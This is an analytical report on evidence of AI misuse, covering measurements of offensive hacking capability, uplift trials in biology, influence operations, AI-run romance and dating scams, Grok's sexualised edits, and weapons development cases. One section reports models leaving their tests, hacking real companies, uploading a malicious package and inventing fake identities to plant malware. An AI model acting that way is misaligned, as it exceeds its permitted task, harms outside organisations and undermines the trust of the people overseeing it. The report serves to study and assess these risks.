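Lyptus Research, an AI safety research company, later tested models with help from ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives a task length of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, again at a 50 percent success rate. Lyptus estimated that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months since 2019.

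Most of the apparent jump from six minutes to three hours between the two studies must come from differences in how the researchers tested the models. The models Lyptus tested came out about eight months after Peters's first estimate, so plotting the two studies together would imply a doubling every seven weeks. Neither study found anything close to that within its own data.

AISI's measurements are easier to compare across models because it uses the same set of tasks and the same computing limit. At the 80 percent success rate AISI requires, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could handle was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The revision raised the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost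 sixfold.

The February estimate doesn't depend on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5 months. The estimate is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's results for software tasks. But AISI had timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks, and it relied on estimates of how long an expert would take for the rest.

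Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than this trend predicted, and AISI could no longer measure their limits properly. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so AISI can't tell from them how long a task would have to be before the model started to fail.

AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. An attacker has no reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens. AISI allowed up to 100 million in its tests on The Last Ones and thinks the models would have done even better with more.

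### Randomised trials of uplift

The simulated networks and timed tasks measure what a model can do alone, but not uplift, which is how much a model improves what people can do. A randomised trial can measure uplift because researchers choose at random who gets a model, so the two groups should otherwise be similar.

For hacking, researchers could ask beginners to attack copies of Brackwell's network and give half of the beginners a model. The Zero Energy results suggest that the difference between the two groups could be very large, because GPT-6.2 Astra needed only a general goal. But AISI's own staff set up those attacks. A beginner might choose a poor goal, give up early or fail to get past the safeguards, so the results for models working alone can't replace a trial with beginners.

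In biology, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested whether a model would help beginners with practical work similar to that needed to make a virus. There was good reason to expect it to help, since OpenAI's o3 had, according to METR (2026), outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties.

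The trial lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Seventy-seven participants could use the internet and then-current frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, received no instructions beyond safety and AI training, and could try each task as often as they liked.

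The trial found no significant difference on its main measure. Four people in the group with models (5.2 percent) and five in the internet-only group (6.6 percent) completed the three central tasks. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect in either direction. The 95 percent confidence interval for the model group's success rate runs from a quarter of the internet-only group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

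The models may have helped with parts of the work. In the cell culture task, 68.8 percent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

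Because the numbers were small, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. This is much weaker evidence than a clear difference on the main measure would have been, because they chose the analysis after the trial and the range includes 1, which would mean no effect.

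Participants' conversations with the models suggest why expert-level answers helped so little. The models gave useful instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes when a task required specific DNA sequences or materials, and beginners had little chance of noticing these mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the group with access to the models had a lower opinion of them at the end than in the second week.

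*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a far larger effect. On eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. Beginners with models also beat experts on three of the four sets with an expert comparison. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, so the beginners were sometimes making the results worse.

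These two results are compatible because someone can complete a task on a computer by copying a model's correct answer, but in a laboratory they still have to carry out the work by hand. Hacking is much more like Zhang's tasks, and an agent doesn't need a person to copy its answers, so the null result in the laboratory is little reassurance about hacking. That result also applies only to models from mid-2025, and researchers would have to repeat the trial with newer ones to find out whether uplift in the laboratory has grown.

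### Real companies, no attacker

In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into real organisations' systems while developers were testing the models' hacking abilities. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that the models used basic methods in most cases, such as trying exposed passwords. OpenAI's case was the attack on Hugging Face.

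Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public website where programmers share software. Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) covered Google's case.

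*More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes an incident at AISI in which an agent invented false identities to plant malware. On the same day, OpenAI disclosed two more cases of its models escaping their tests, including one in which a model broke into a real website.

None of these incidents was misuse, but it is harder to say whether they were accidents or misalignment. A model that sincerely believes it is attacking a fictional company is making a mistake. But in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged Claude's behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

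AISI later tested whether GPT-6 Astra would behave this way, using another model to simulate the entire test so that nothing could reach a real company. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, for example by creating fake identities to deceive software developers. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such activity, so the results show what the model attempted, not how often it would succeed in public use.

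The incidents bear on the question of who the primary actor is because the models sometimes ended up choosing the victim, whereas people made that decision in GTG-1002 and probably with exploit_agent. But the models attacked outside organisations by leaving their tests and straying from their tasks. This doesn't show that a criminal could rely on a model to steal from a chosen target, such as taking Brackwell's customer database for extortion.

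The models broke into real organisations in these incidents, which also addresses the objection that success on simulated networks might depend on an artificial target. But the developers did not say how many tests had passed without an intrusion, and an organisation with exposed passwords is an easy target. The incidents are strong evidence that intrusion is possible without a human attacker, but they provide little evidence about how often it would work.

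### Why attacks lag behind the tests

By autumn 2026, software companies were fixing flaws at a record rate, partly because AI had made them easier to find. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the makers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. But Martin (2026) reported on 3 November, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks on such flaws. Horne expected the number of incidents to rise in the coming months.

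Three weeks later, the centre reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, but the agents' tools offered "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre attributes the rise largely to freely available attack frameworks, combined with cheap open-weight models or access from illegal resellers. This differs greatly from the original research that AISI saw in Zero Energy.

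Part of the explanation is that most attackers can't get the models AISI tested. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only in mid-November, with tighter safeguards for the public and a more permissive version for vetted security specialists. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview from the start. AISI tested the Astra models without those barriers, so its results are closer to what an attacker could do with a stolen specialist account, or with a future open-weight model of the same ability.

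Attackers may also have little need for a better model. If an exposed password opens Brackwell's booking server, a criminal gains nothing from an agent that can discover a new flaw. Real networks may also have people monitoring them, who would be likely to notice an agent trying hundreds of things in 15 hours. Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy shows how a model would cope with such monitoring.

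However, the gap may be smaller than it looks. Investigators often can't tell that an attacker used AI, and an unknown flaw may go unnoticed for months. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the centre, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, so many victims may be no better protected than AISI's simulated companies.

AISI could learn more about current attackers by running Zero Energy with the open-weight models and frameworks those attackers already use. It has said it will test models from other developers. If an open-weight model took control of the network, restricted access to better models could no longer explain the lack of similar attacks. If it failed, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, restricted access would remain a plausible explanation for at least part of that lack.

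## Influence operations, fraud and sexual imagery

Most of the evidence on propaganda, fraud and sexual images consists of counts of people reached, money lost or images made, because researchers can't test propaganda on a copy of a country's voters the way they can test hacking on a copy of a company's network. These harms also depend less on technical skill than hacking does, since a crude lie that reaches many people can do more damage than a polished one that reaches nobody.

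### The Breakout Scale

An influence operation tries to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Outsiders find it hard to judge whether such an operation has worked. In May 2016 a Russian propaganda agency secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston. Fewer than a dozen people came to one and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt. In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo (2020) says he first considered this a success, but argues that nobody can tell whether it was without knowing what the organisers wanted.

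Nimmo's alternative is to record how far a message spreads from the place where the operators planted it. A breakout happens when people outside the operation carry the message to a new audience. Suppose a competitor starts a false rumour that Brackwell Freight, the invented haulage firm, dumps chemicals in rivers:

| Category | Definition | The Brackwell rumour |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no breakout | Fake accounts on X repeat it to each other |
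| Two | One platform with a breakout, or several without | Real X users share it, or fake accounts also post it on Facebook and nobody responds |
| Three | Several platforms, with breakouts | Real users spread it on X, Facebook and TikTok |
| Four | Mainstream media carry it | A regional newspaper reports it |
| Five | A celebrity, politician or similar figure repeats it | A candidate for mayor mentions it in a speech |
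| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | The council bans Brackwell's lorries |

The number of posts doesn't affect the rating. Ten thousand posts that only fake accounts read would still be in Category One. The scale measures only potential impact, since the newspaper's readers may not believe the rumour. An operation can also fall back down the scale if its later messages don't spread.

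### From Category One to Category Five

In May 2024 OpenAI exposed five influence operations from China, Iran, Israel and Russia that had mostly used its models to write posts and comments. None rated higher than Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

Two years later, some campaigns were still doing much the same thing with the same result. In June 2026 OpenAI described two from China. In one, users who probably worked for a private technology company with provincial government clients posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. In the other, users asked for cartoons criticising American tariffs that included Donald Trump but left out Xi Jinping. Connected accounts falsely claimed that somebody had stolen their ChatGPT data.

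OpenAI put the tariff campaign in Category One. It didn't rate the data-centre campaign separately, but that campaign fits Category Two better because it posted on several platforms. OpenAI found no meaningful breakout for either campaign. It builds data centres and was a target of the second campaign, so it had its own reasons to publicise both, but it reported that neither had attracted much of an audience.

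The French case that Anthropic reported in September was much larger. A digital advertising agency used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 false news sites. It sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. About 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 fake commenters promoted the articles. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two because it found no spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts.

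A Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four. A Russian speaker in Bangui used Claude to turn pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into scripts for the FM station Radio Lengo Songo. Claude also wrote staff contracts that required loyalty to the president and to Russia, and helped decide which employees to fire. It refused a request to name real people as militants, which could have led to security action against them.

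Nimmo's Category Four is for messages that spread from social media to the mainstream press. Investigators had found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded the station in 2017, so its own broadcasts don't count as a breakout. The message broke out when other local news outlets carried it. The broadcasts still reached listeners, but the operation didn't have to win that audience with better writing.

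Anthropic applied the scale loosely in other cases too. It put a Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence that they had reached a wider audience. Under Nimmo's definition, the operation belongs in Category Two. Anthropic also rated a campaign it linked to officials in the United Arab Emirates as Category Three, mainly because the campaign ran on several platforms.

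### Two Russian front organisations

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Its website promoted a "sovereignty index" that portrayed Russia favorably. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reported that the site also listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

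The operators used ChatGPT mainly for posts promoting the site and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. Most posts got few views, but the related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category Three.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, covered a more successful operation. Russian operators ran a front called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They mostly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the operation Category Five and had not previously disrupted one at that level.

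ChatGPT wrote little of what the public saw. The operators mainly used it to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with its models. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of the centre's published work was original research by local employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators did use ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that they also impersonated officials and tricked schools into holding events that could be used for propaganda.

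Some of the evidence that the operation succeeded comes from the operators' own reports, and people tend to exaggerate when they report to a boss. But some of the operation's claims spread far enough that officials denied them. Those denials are better evidence because the operators couldn't have written them.

| Operation | AI's main contribution | How it reached people | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
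| Chinese tariff campaign | Comments and cartoons | Fake X accounts | One |
| French agency | At least 8,913 articles | New websites and fake X accounts | Two |
| Burke Institute | Posts promoting a website | Social media and Telegram channels | Low Three |
| Radio Lengo Songo | Scripts, contracts and posts | An established radio station | Four |
| Social Research Center | Internal reports | Local staff, schools and news outlets | Five |

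The highest rating rose from Two in May 2024 to Five in October 2026, but probably not because models improved. The operation rated Five relied on unwitting employees, and another that published thousands of AI-written articles attracted few readers.

### Why more output did not bring more readers

Propagandists were usually limited by the size of their audience rather than by how much they could write. New websites and accounts start with almost no audience, so doubling the number of articles adds few readers. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI compared posts that a model had written in the same batch and found that some received tens of thousands of views and others almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the accounts posting them probably mattered more than the use of AI.

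The same difference appeared within a single Iranian campaign that OpenAI exposed in October. The operators invented seven Western journalists and used ChatGPT to edit articles and pitch them to editors. Real news outlets published nearly 100 of the articles, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). The operators also posted many AI-written comments on social media, which appeared to draw little attention. The comments lacked the existing readership that the outlets gave the articles.

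High output can also expose an operation. The French agency's sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. The agency hosted about 70 supposedly independent newsrooms on one system, so investigators who found one could find the rest.

Some audiences are fake as well. A Turkish company used Claude to build a platform that managed about 1,000 fake X accounts, mainly to influence Malaysian politics. Someone requested one million artificial views for the Malaysian prime minister's account. In an earlier case, OpenAI found an operation whose X account had 17,000 followers, but the operators had probably taken over the account from someone else.

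In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that propagandists from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia had used Gemini for research, articles and code, but that none of these attempts had produced "breakthrough capabilities". Google had not found the generated material in public, so it based this conclusion on what people asked for, not on how audiences responded. It did find pro-Russian videos that probably used cloned voices to impersonate real journalists. The campaign had made fake news videos for years, and cloning made them more convincing.

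AI companies may also underestimate how many readers AI could bring to influence operations. Anthropic often detects an operation while people are still building it, and it stopped the French network before the network gained an audience. Operations that AI companies miss may grow for years.

The Breakout Scale can underrate operations that don't need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns that try to go viral but has limits for others. Anthropic described one such operation by people it linked to the Iranian exile group MEK. They had Claude read about 8,400 posts by a real activist and copy his style, then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. They also analysed nearly 52,000 messages to build psychological profiles of people in Iran. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two,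 but someone who confided in the false activist could be harmed much more than someone who scrolled past a false headline.

The Emirati campaign produced testimony for two people to deliver to the UN Human Rights Council, where persuading a few diplomats could matter more than reaching millions of X users. Anthropic mentions testimony delivered in a live session in its summary of trends, but says in its account of the case that it could not confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience.

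Even a high rating doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that researchers should compare people's behaviour with what would probably have happened without the operation. None of the developers' case reports includes such a comparison. There is therefore good evidence that AI increased output, weak evidence that it increased audiences, and almost no evidence on whether it changed opinions or votes.

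In most of these operations, AI was an assistant or an operator. The Bangladeshi propagandist came closest to removing people from production. One program had Claude generate batches of 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 image prompts, and another scheduled the finished videos on YouTube. Anthropic reported at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 prompts, which corresponds to exactly 100 batches. This was more automation than autonomy, because a person had set the political line, audience and format in advance. Claude had more freedom in the false activist's conversations, since it had to respond to whatever his contacts wrote, but people had still chosen whom to deceive and why.

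### Scams that run on conversation

A scammer who sends 10,000 messages and robs ten people may make a good living, so cheap text is worth more to a scammer than to a propagandist, who needs a large audience. Fraud also takes a lot of labour after the first message, because somebody has to keep each victim talking for days or weeks.

In February 2026 OpenAI reported on a scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men. Paid advertisements led them to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent them to Telegram. There, workers using ChatGPT and automated accounts pressed them to pay for "missions" that would supposedly lead to a date. The scammers estimated how much they could take from each victim in a final payment they called the "kill", and had ChatGPT write daily reports listing these amounts.

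OpenAI believes the scam probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. The scammers' own messages suggest they took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. One victim received a demand for 20.5 million rupiah. OpenAI converted this to $12,000, but it is closer to $1,200, so the other dollar figures in this case may also be unreliable.

A second group, also probably in Cambodia, targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. It used ChatGPT to pose as at least six law firms and offer to recover the losses for a fee. Translation was the most common task, but ChatGPT also produced a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms had issued public warnings about the scam, which confirm that it existed but not how much AI contributed to it.

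Anthropic's case was the most automated. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps, mostly for users in the United States, and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 Claude personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Users had to buy coins to keep chatting. The studio also hired real people, roughly one for every three AI personas, to make video calls and follow users on social media so that the apps seemed genuine.

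If a person could write one message a minute, 2.36 million messages would take about 39,000 hours, or two weeks' work for nearly 500 full-time staff. This estimate roughly measures the labour Claude replaced, not the harm. Anthropic did not say how much users paid, and some may have paid nothing.

The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play app and didn't mention the coins or the deception. In a few conversations, Claude recognised in its reasoning that users were ill or in distress, but continued the role-play. This case is difficult for safeguards because each message could be harmless in an honest app.

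### An AI scammer against human ones

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studied romance-baiting, in which a scammer gets a victim's attention, builds an emotional bond and then takes their money. Criminal gangs often force trafficked workers in guarded compounds to talk to dozens of victims at once. The paper compared an AI agent with human operators over seven days of conversation.

Participants trusted the AI agent more than the human operators, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.007). When asked to do something, 46 percent complied with a request from the agent, compared with 18 percent for the humans.

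*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) treats this as direct evidence that AI already outperforms people at building trust and getting victims to comply. The experiment supports that claim for a week of conversation under controlled conditions. It doesn't show that an agent would be 2.5 times as good at stealing savings, because complying with a request in a study is very different from sending a stranger $10,000. Experienced scammers might also do better than the experiment's human operators.

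The experiment also tested popular safety filters, which flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations. This fits Anthropic's experience with the dating apps, where the harm came from the purpose of the conversation and was hard to see in any one message.

### How much money AI fraud takes

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses for 2025, up from $16.6 billion the year before. About 22,000 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million, or roughly 4 percent of the total. Even if AI had caused all of these losses and there had been no such losses in 2024, they would account for only about a fifth of the increase.

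The true share could be much higher. A victim may recognise a fake video of a celebrity but is unlikely to know that ChatGPT translated a scammer's messages. But a person who lost money after seeing a fake video might have fallen for an ordinary advertisement too. The FBI's figure covers only losses where somebody noticed or suspected AI, so it can't show how much fraud AI added.

AI's role in fraud seems to be growing. In a 2025 case, Anthropic found a Telegram bot that used a model as an assistant, to write dating messages for other scammers to send. In the 2026 network, Claude held the conversations itself, as the operator of a scheme for which the studio had written the personas, set the stages of each conversation and designed the payment system. These were different groups, so the comparison doesn't prove that scammers in general have made the same change.

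### Grok and the editing of real people's photographs

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Many replied to a woman's post and told Grok to put her in a bikini or transparent clothing. Grok often did so and posted the result publicly, where the woman and her followers could see it.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. It estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The figure of 23,000 is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so allowing for sampling error alone, the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

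The group did not examine users' instructions, so its estimate of 3 million images includes an unknown number that show invented people, and perhaps some that show people who had agreed to the edits. It is a good estimate of how much sexualised material Grok produced, but not of the number of victims.

Grok could edit a photograph from a one-sentence instruction in plain language while keeping the person's face and surroundings recognisable, so anyone could use it to fake images of a particular person. Earlier image models could generate realistic images of strangers, but faking a particular person usually required specialised software, a dedicated "nudify" app or some skill.

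Other companies' models could also edit photographs, but Grok caused harm on this scale because it had weak safeguards and was built into a social network full of pictures of real people. In January 2026, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation, X announced measures to stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. These measures were safeguards and did not remove the model's underlying ability to make such edits.

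### Abuse videos

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and works to get it removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. About 65 percent of the 2025 videos fell into the most severe category in British law. In January 2026, its analysts found criminal images of girls on a dark-web forum whose users said they had made the images with Grok.

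Better searching alone is unlikely to explain a 265-fold rise in videos in one year. The main technical change was that models could now generate realistic video with consistent people and movement, whereas earlier ones had mostly produced still images or short, distorted clips. The charity counts only the videos it finds, so its figures don't show how many exist or how many offenders made them, and one person with a suitable model could produce hundreds.

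These figures are stronger evidence of a change between model generations than anything in the influence cases, because the model's output is itself harmful. A false article does little until somebody reads it, whereas a sexual image of a real child is harmful even if only one offender has it. AI-generated material can also include the faces of children who were previously abused.

The AI in these cases is an operator, in that a person chooses the victim and describes the image, and the model does nearly all the work of making it. More autonomy would add little, since a single request is enough to produce the image. X can restrict what Grok does for its users, but no company can take back an open-weight image or video model that people have already downloaded.

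## Biology, weapons, surveillance and planned violence

Scams and sexual images made with AI are common enough to tally, but the public record contains only a few dozen cases that involve AI in biological weapons, missiles or mass killings. Most of the biology and weapons cases come from Anthropic's September 2026 report. A model can design an experiment or write a missile's software, but people still have to run the experiment or launch the missile. The share of steps a model completes is therefore a poor guide to its role, so it helps to ask who chose the goal, who did the skilled work and who acted in the physical world.

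### Five biology cases

Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could help someone develop biological weapons. It said it was not claiming that the scientists intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

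| Subject | What the researchers wanted | What Anthropic's filters blocked | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | A grant application for experiments that could make the virus more dangerous | The requests for help with the application | Later, editing of the research documents |
| Bird flu | Help planning, analysing and writing up a study of how the virus adapts to mammals | This work on Anthropic's stronger models | Mainly clerical help, by Anthropic's estimate |
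| Poxviruses | A grant application on how the viruses evade the immune system | Nothing | A complete draft in about an hour |
| Venoms | A catalogue of venom molecules and software for designing new ones | Very little | Help building both |
| Toxins | Computer redesign of toxins, and progress reports | Very little | Help with the research and the reports |

Mosquitoes spread chikungunya, which can cause severe pain for months. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. According to The Next Web, Jacob Klein of Anthropic told The New York Times that the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon, but found such work at a military institution concerning.

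The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developers had set up a competitor's model to handle requests that Claude would refuse, so Anthropic's filters could keep Claude from helping without stopping the work. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. Claude later helped edit documents that led Anthropic to infer that the research had gone beyond a proposal.

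The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Because of filters on the stronger models, the researcher was limited to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic estimated gave much less uplift than a more capable model would have. The other four cases have no specific estimate of uplift.

Anthropic says the bird flu plan was at a very early stage, but also calls the case evidence of "active wet-lab research programs". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile. Labels in the researcher's data suggested that the group probably had virus samples. That is good evidence that there was a working laboratory, but not that anyone had made a more dangerous virus.

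Claude Opus 5 did the largest share of the skilled work in the poxvirus case, writing the central hypothesis, designing the experiments and planning the statistics. The filters allowed this because the application focused on weakening the virus. The work was only a plan, and Anthropic doesn't report that the laboratory carried it out.

Anthropic concluded that the five published cases were not evidence of an imminent biological threat that Claude had made worse. It also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so the five cases are unusual even among the users who worried Anthropic most.

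### Dual use

Biology is dual use, which means the same knowledge can serve peaceful and harmful purposes. Several countries tried to turn botulinum toxin into a weapon, and doctors now use tiny doses of it, as Botox, to treat migraines. A study of how a virus evades the immune system could help someone design a vaccine or a more dangerous virus. People with either goal might send Claude the same request, because a request usually describes the experiment and not what the person will do with the results.

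The scientist may not know the purpose of the work either. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and most believed they were doing basic or defensive science. If one who believed this had asked Claude for help, even an honest explanation of the work would have been misleading.

Secrecy is weak evidence of harmful intent. The users in all five cases got around Anthropic's regional restrictions, but anyone in a blocked country has to do that to use Claude, whatever their purpose. More suspiciously, the toxin researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in reports to a national research programme. That could mean a hidden weapons project, but scientists also conceal details from competitors.

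Harmful intent is also rare, so even a good filter will mostly flag honest people. Suppose one in every 1,000 requests about a dangerous virus comes from a weapons programme, and a filter flags 90 percent of those requests and 5 percent of the honest ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would flag 90 from weapons programmes and almost 5,000 from honest users. Fewer than 2 percent of the flagged requests would come from weapons programmes.

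Anthropic therefore argues that filters are not enough, and that developers should offer their most advanced biology capabilities only to users whose identity and institution they have checked. This would keep out people who can't show where they work, but it would be less effective against a scientist at a respected institute whose research serves a weapons programme.

None of the five cases is clearly misuse, because nobody has shown that the scientists meant to cause harm. The scientists did break Anthropic's rules on where people may use Claude. The cases are better evidence that scientists doing potentially dangerous work want to use frontier models than that anyone is using the models to build a biological weapon.

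Expertise alone rarely leads to an attack. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and related fields each year, but the deadliest biological attack in modern US history is still the anthrax letters of 2001. They killed five people. AI could increase the risk most by giving skills to people who want to kill but lack the training. The randomised laboratory trial with beginners found no significant improvement on its main measure, and Anthropic's cases are not evidence either way because they all involved working scientists.

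People or institutions chose the goal in all five cases and did any laboratory work themselves. Claude was an assistant throughout, but its share of the skilled work ranged from editing to designing a whole study. In the poxvirus case, it did work that would normally take an experienced scientist much longer than an hour.

### Weapons software and working weapons

Intent is easier to judge in Anthropic's six weapons cases, because a guided missile has few peaceful uses. Three of the operations were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four of them, people used Claude to develop weapons or related software:

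| Operation | What Claude helped produce | Furthest stage Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Rockets and missiles in Yemen | Guidance software | A test launch, which apparently failed |
| Russian drone swarm | Software for coordination and targeting | Simulations, and some code running on real circuit boards |
| Chinese air-defence targeting | About 16 software modules | A twelfth version of the software |
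| Chinese anti-torpedo system | A specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages | Documents, some control software and a test plan |

None of these operations is known to have produced a weapon that anyone used in combat.

The Yemeni group came closest. It was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. The group used Claude Code in place of software engineers, running several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of its requests.

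Within hours of test-firing a guided rocket, the group asked Claude to help work out why the test had failed. A rocket can fail for many reasons unrelated to its software, so the failure is weak evidence about the quality of Claude's work. The group had also built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude, so even after Anthropic banned its accounts, it kept some of what it had gained.

A team in Russia, probably freelancers, began work on a swarm of explosive drones in mid-May 2026. The team trained the drones' image recognition on combat footage from Ukraine and used a point in the Donetsk region as its demonstration target. It said it had received money from Russian state bodies, including the defence ministry, but Anthropic couldn't verify this.

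The team designed the drones so that a small onboard language model could select targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval. If anyone flew such a swarm, the onboard model, not Claude, could choose whom to kill. Claude's role was limited to engineering and ended before any reported flight.

The Chinese air-defence software estimated what an opponent's radars could detect, assessed how well jamming would work and ranked targets by which to attack first. Anthropic linked the software's developer to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. During the project, the developer changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases, missile batteries and a command bunker. The scenario isn't evidence of a decision to attack, because armed forces plan for many wars they never fight. Anthropic did not report that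 any military unit had adopted the software.

In these four cases, people chose what to build and already had relevant expertise and access to hardware. Claude did much of the skilled writing and programming, but only people built, loaded or launched anything. The uplift was probably mostly saved labour, which may still matter a great deal to a small group that can't hire guidance engineers.

In one of the other two cases, a three-person Chinese team used Claude to research foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers using public sources. In the other, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used it to find suppliers and draft requests for goods with both civilian and military uses, including German-made magnetic sensors.

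Almost any of the manager's emails could have come from an honest importer. But the manager also used Claude to write briefings for a director, and these openly described getting around European trade controls. Anthropic could tell what the manager intended because the manager had written it down, which none of the biologists did.

An Iran-linked user compiled public information into handbooks for targeting US naval forces. The information included ship transponder data and a list of personnel taken from photograph captions. Anthropic found that the work didn't require secret sources, and it doesn't report that anyone used the handbooks in an attack.

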